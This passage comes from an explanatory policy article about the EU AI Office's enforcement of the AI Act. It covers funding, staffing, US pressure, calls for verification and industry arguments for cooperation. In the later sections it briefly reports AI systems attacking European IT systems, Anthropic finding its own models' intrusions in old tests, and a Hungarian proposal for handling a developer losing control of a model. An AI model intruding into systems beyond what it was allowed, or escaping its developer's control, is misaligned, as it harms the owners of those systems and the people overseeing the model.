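Public figures for the AI Office's budget are scarce. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) puts it at €46.5 million, compared with £100 million for Britain's AI Security Institute at its start. The gap in money for testing may be larger still, because the AI Office also has teams for innovation and other policy work. At least two AI Office staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

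Pay is one reason hiring is difficult. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in Dagens PS, blames the EU's rigid salary scales. According to tportal, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission also needs to offer secure contracts and direct lines of communication.

A shortage of staff makes informal contact attractive because a meeting takes fewer people than an evaluation. But it also makes meetings less useful, because the office may lack someone who can tell when an engineer's answer is incomplete. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

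### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies the AI Office supervises most closely are American, and the US government objects to European fines. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helps lead its monitoring of the AI Act, told Dagens PS that the US government might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

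Such warnings have had consequences before. In December 2025, 18 days after the fine against X, the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

Informal talks carry less of this risk because they produce no fine for anyone to denounce. They also make political pressure harder to detect. If the Commission drops a matter after private talks, outsiders cannot know whether it did so because the company solved the problem or because the US government complained. To close formal proceedings, the Commission must at least adopt a decision, even if it doesn't publish that decision.

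American politics may also be shifting. According to a *Financial Times* article that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. The president still controls trade policy and visas for most purposes.

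### Calls to go further

The campaign for tougher enforcement began before the Commission had its powers. In a July letter, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

In an open letter to EU leaders in November, Pour Demain and two other organisations asked for the "full escalation ladder" of formal steps and for the means to verify what developers declare. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they said that the latest models have acquired dangerous hacking skills and that AI systems have already attacked European IT systems.

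Verification is the more important demand, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. If the Commission could fine companies but not check their claims, it would mostly catch those that had admitted a problem. The letter also supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board and argues that these steps would benefit European companies.

The companies argue for cooperation. Tom Gordon, who is responsible for OpenAI's public policy in Europe, said the company had worked closely with the EU on how to apply the Act and would continue to do so, according to tportal. He added that responsible AI could make Europe more competitive. The practical argument is that developers know their models best and can change a safeguard in days, while a formal case takes months or years. Companies may also search less hard for problems if they expect every admission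 to lead to a fine. Anthropic found its models' intrusions through this kind of search, by reviewing its own old tests.

That last argument has merit, because the Act gives companies little credit for being open in informal talks. It supports lower fines for companies that report their own failures, but it doesn't justify a regulator relying on their word. The Commission official who spoke to Soares promised a "constructive dialogue", which the Commission can continue while it tests models itself.

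Some governments want the EU to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently. Finland and Estonia called for this in November, before the European Council's first meeting devoted to AI, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary had asked in October for a team of independent evaluators who already have security clearance, and for a contact point in every member state in case a developer loses control of a model.
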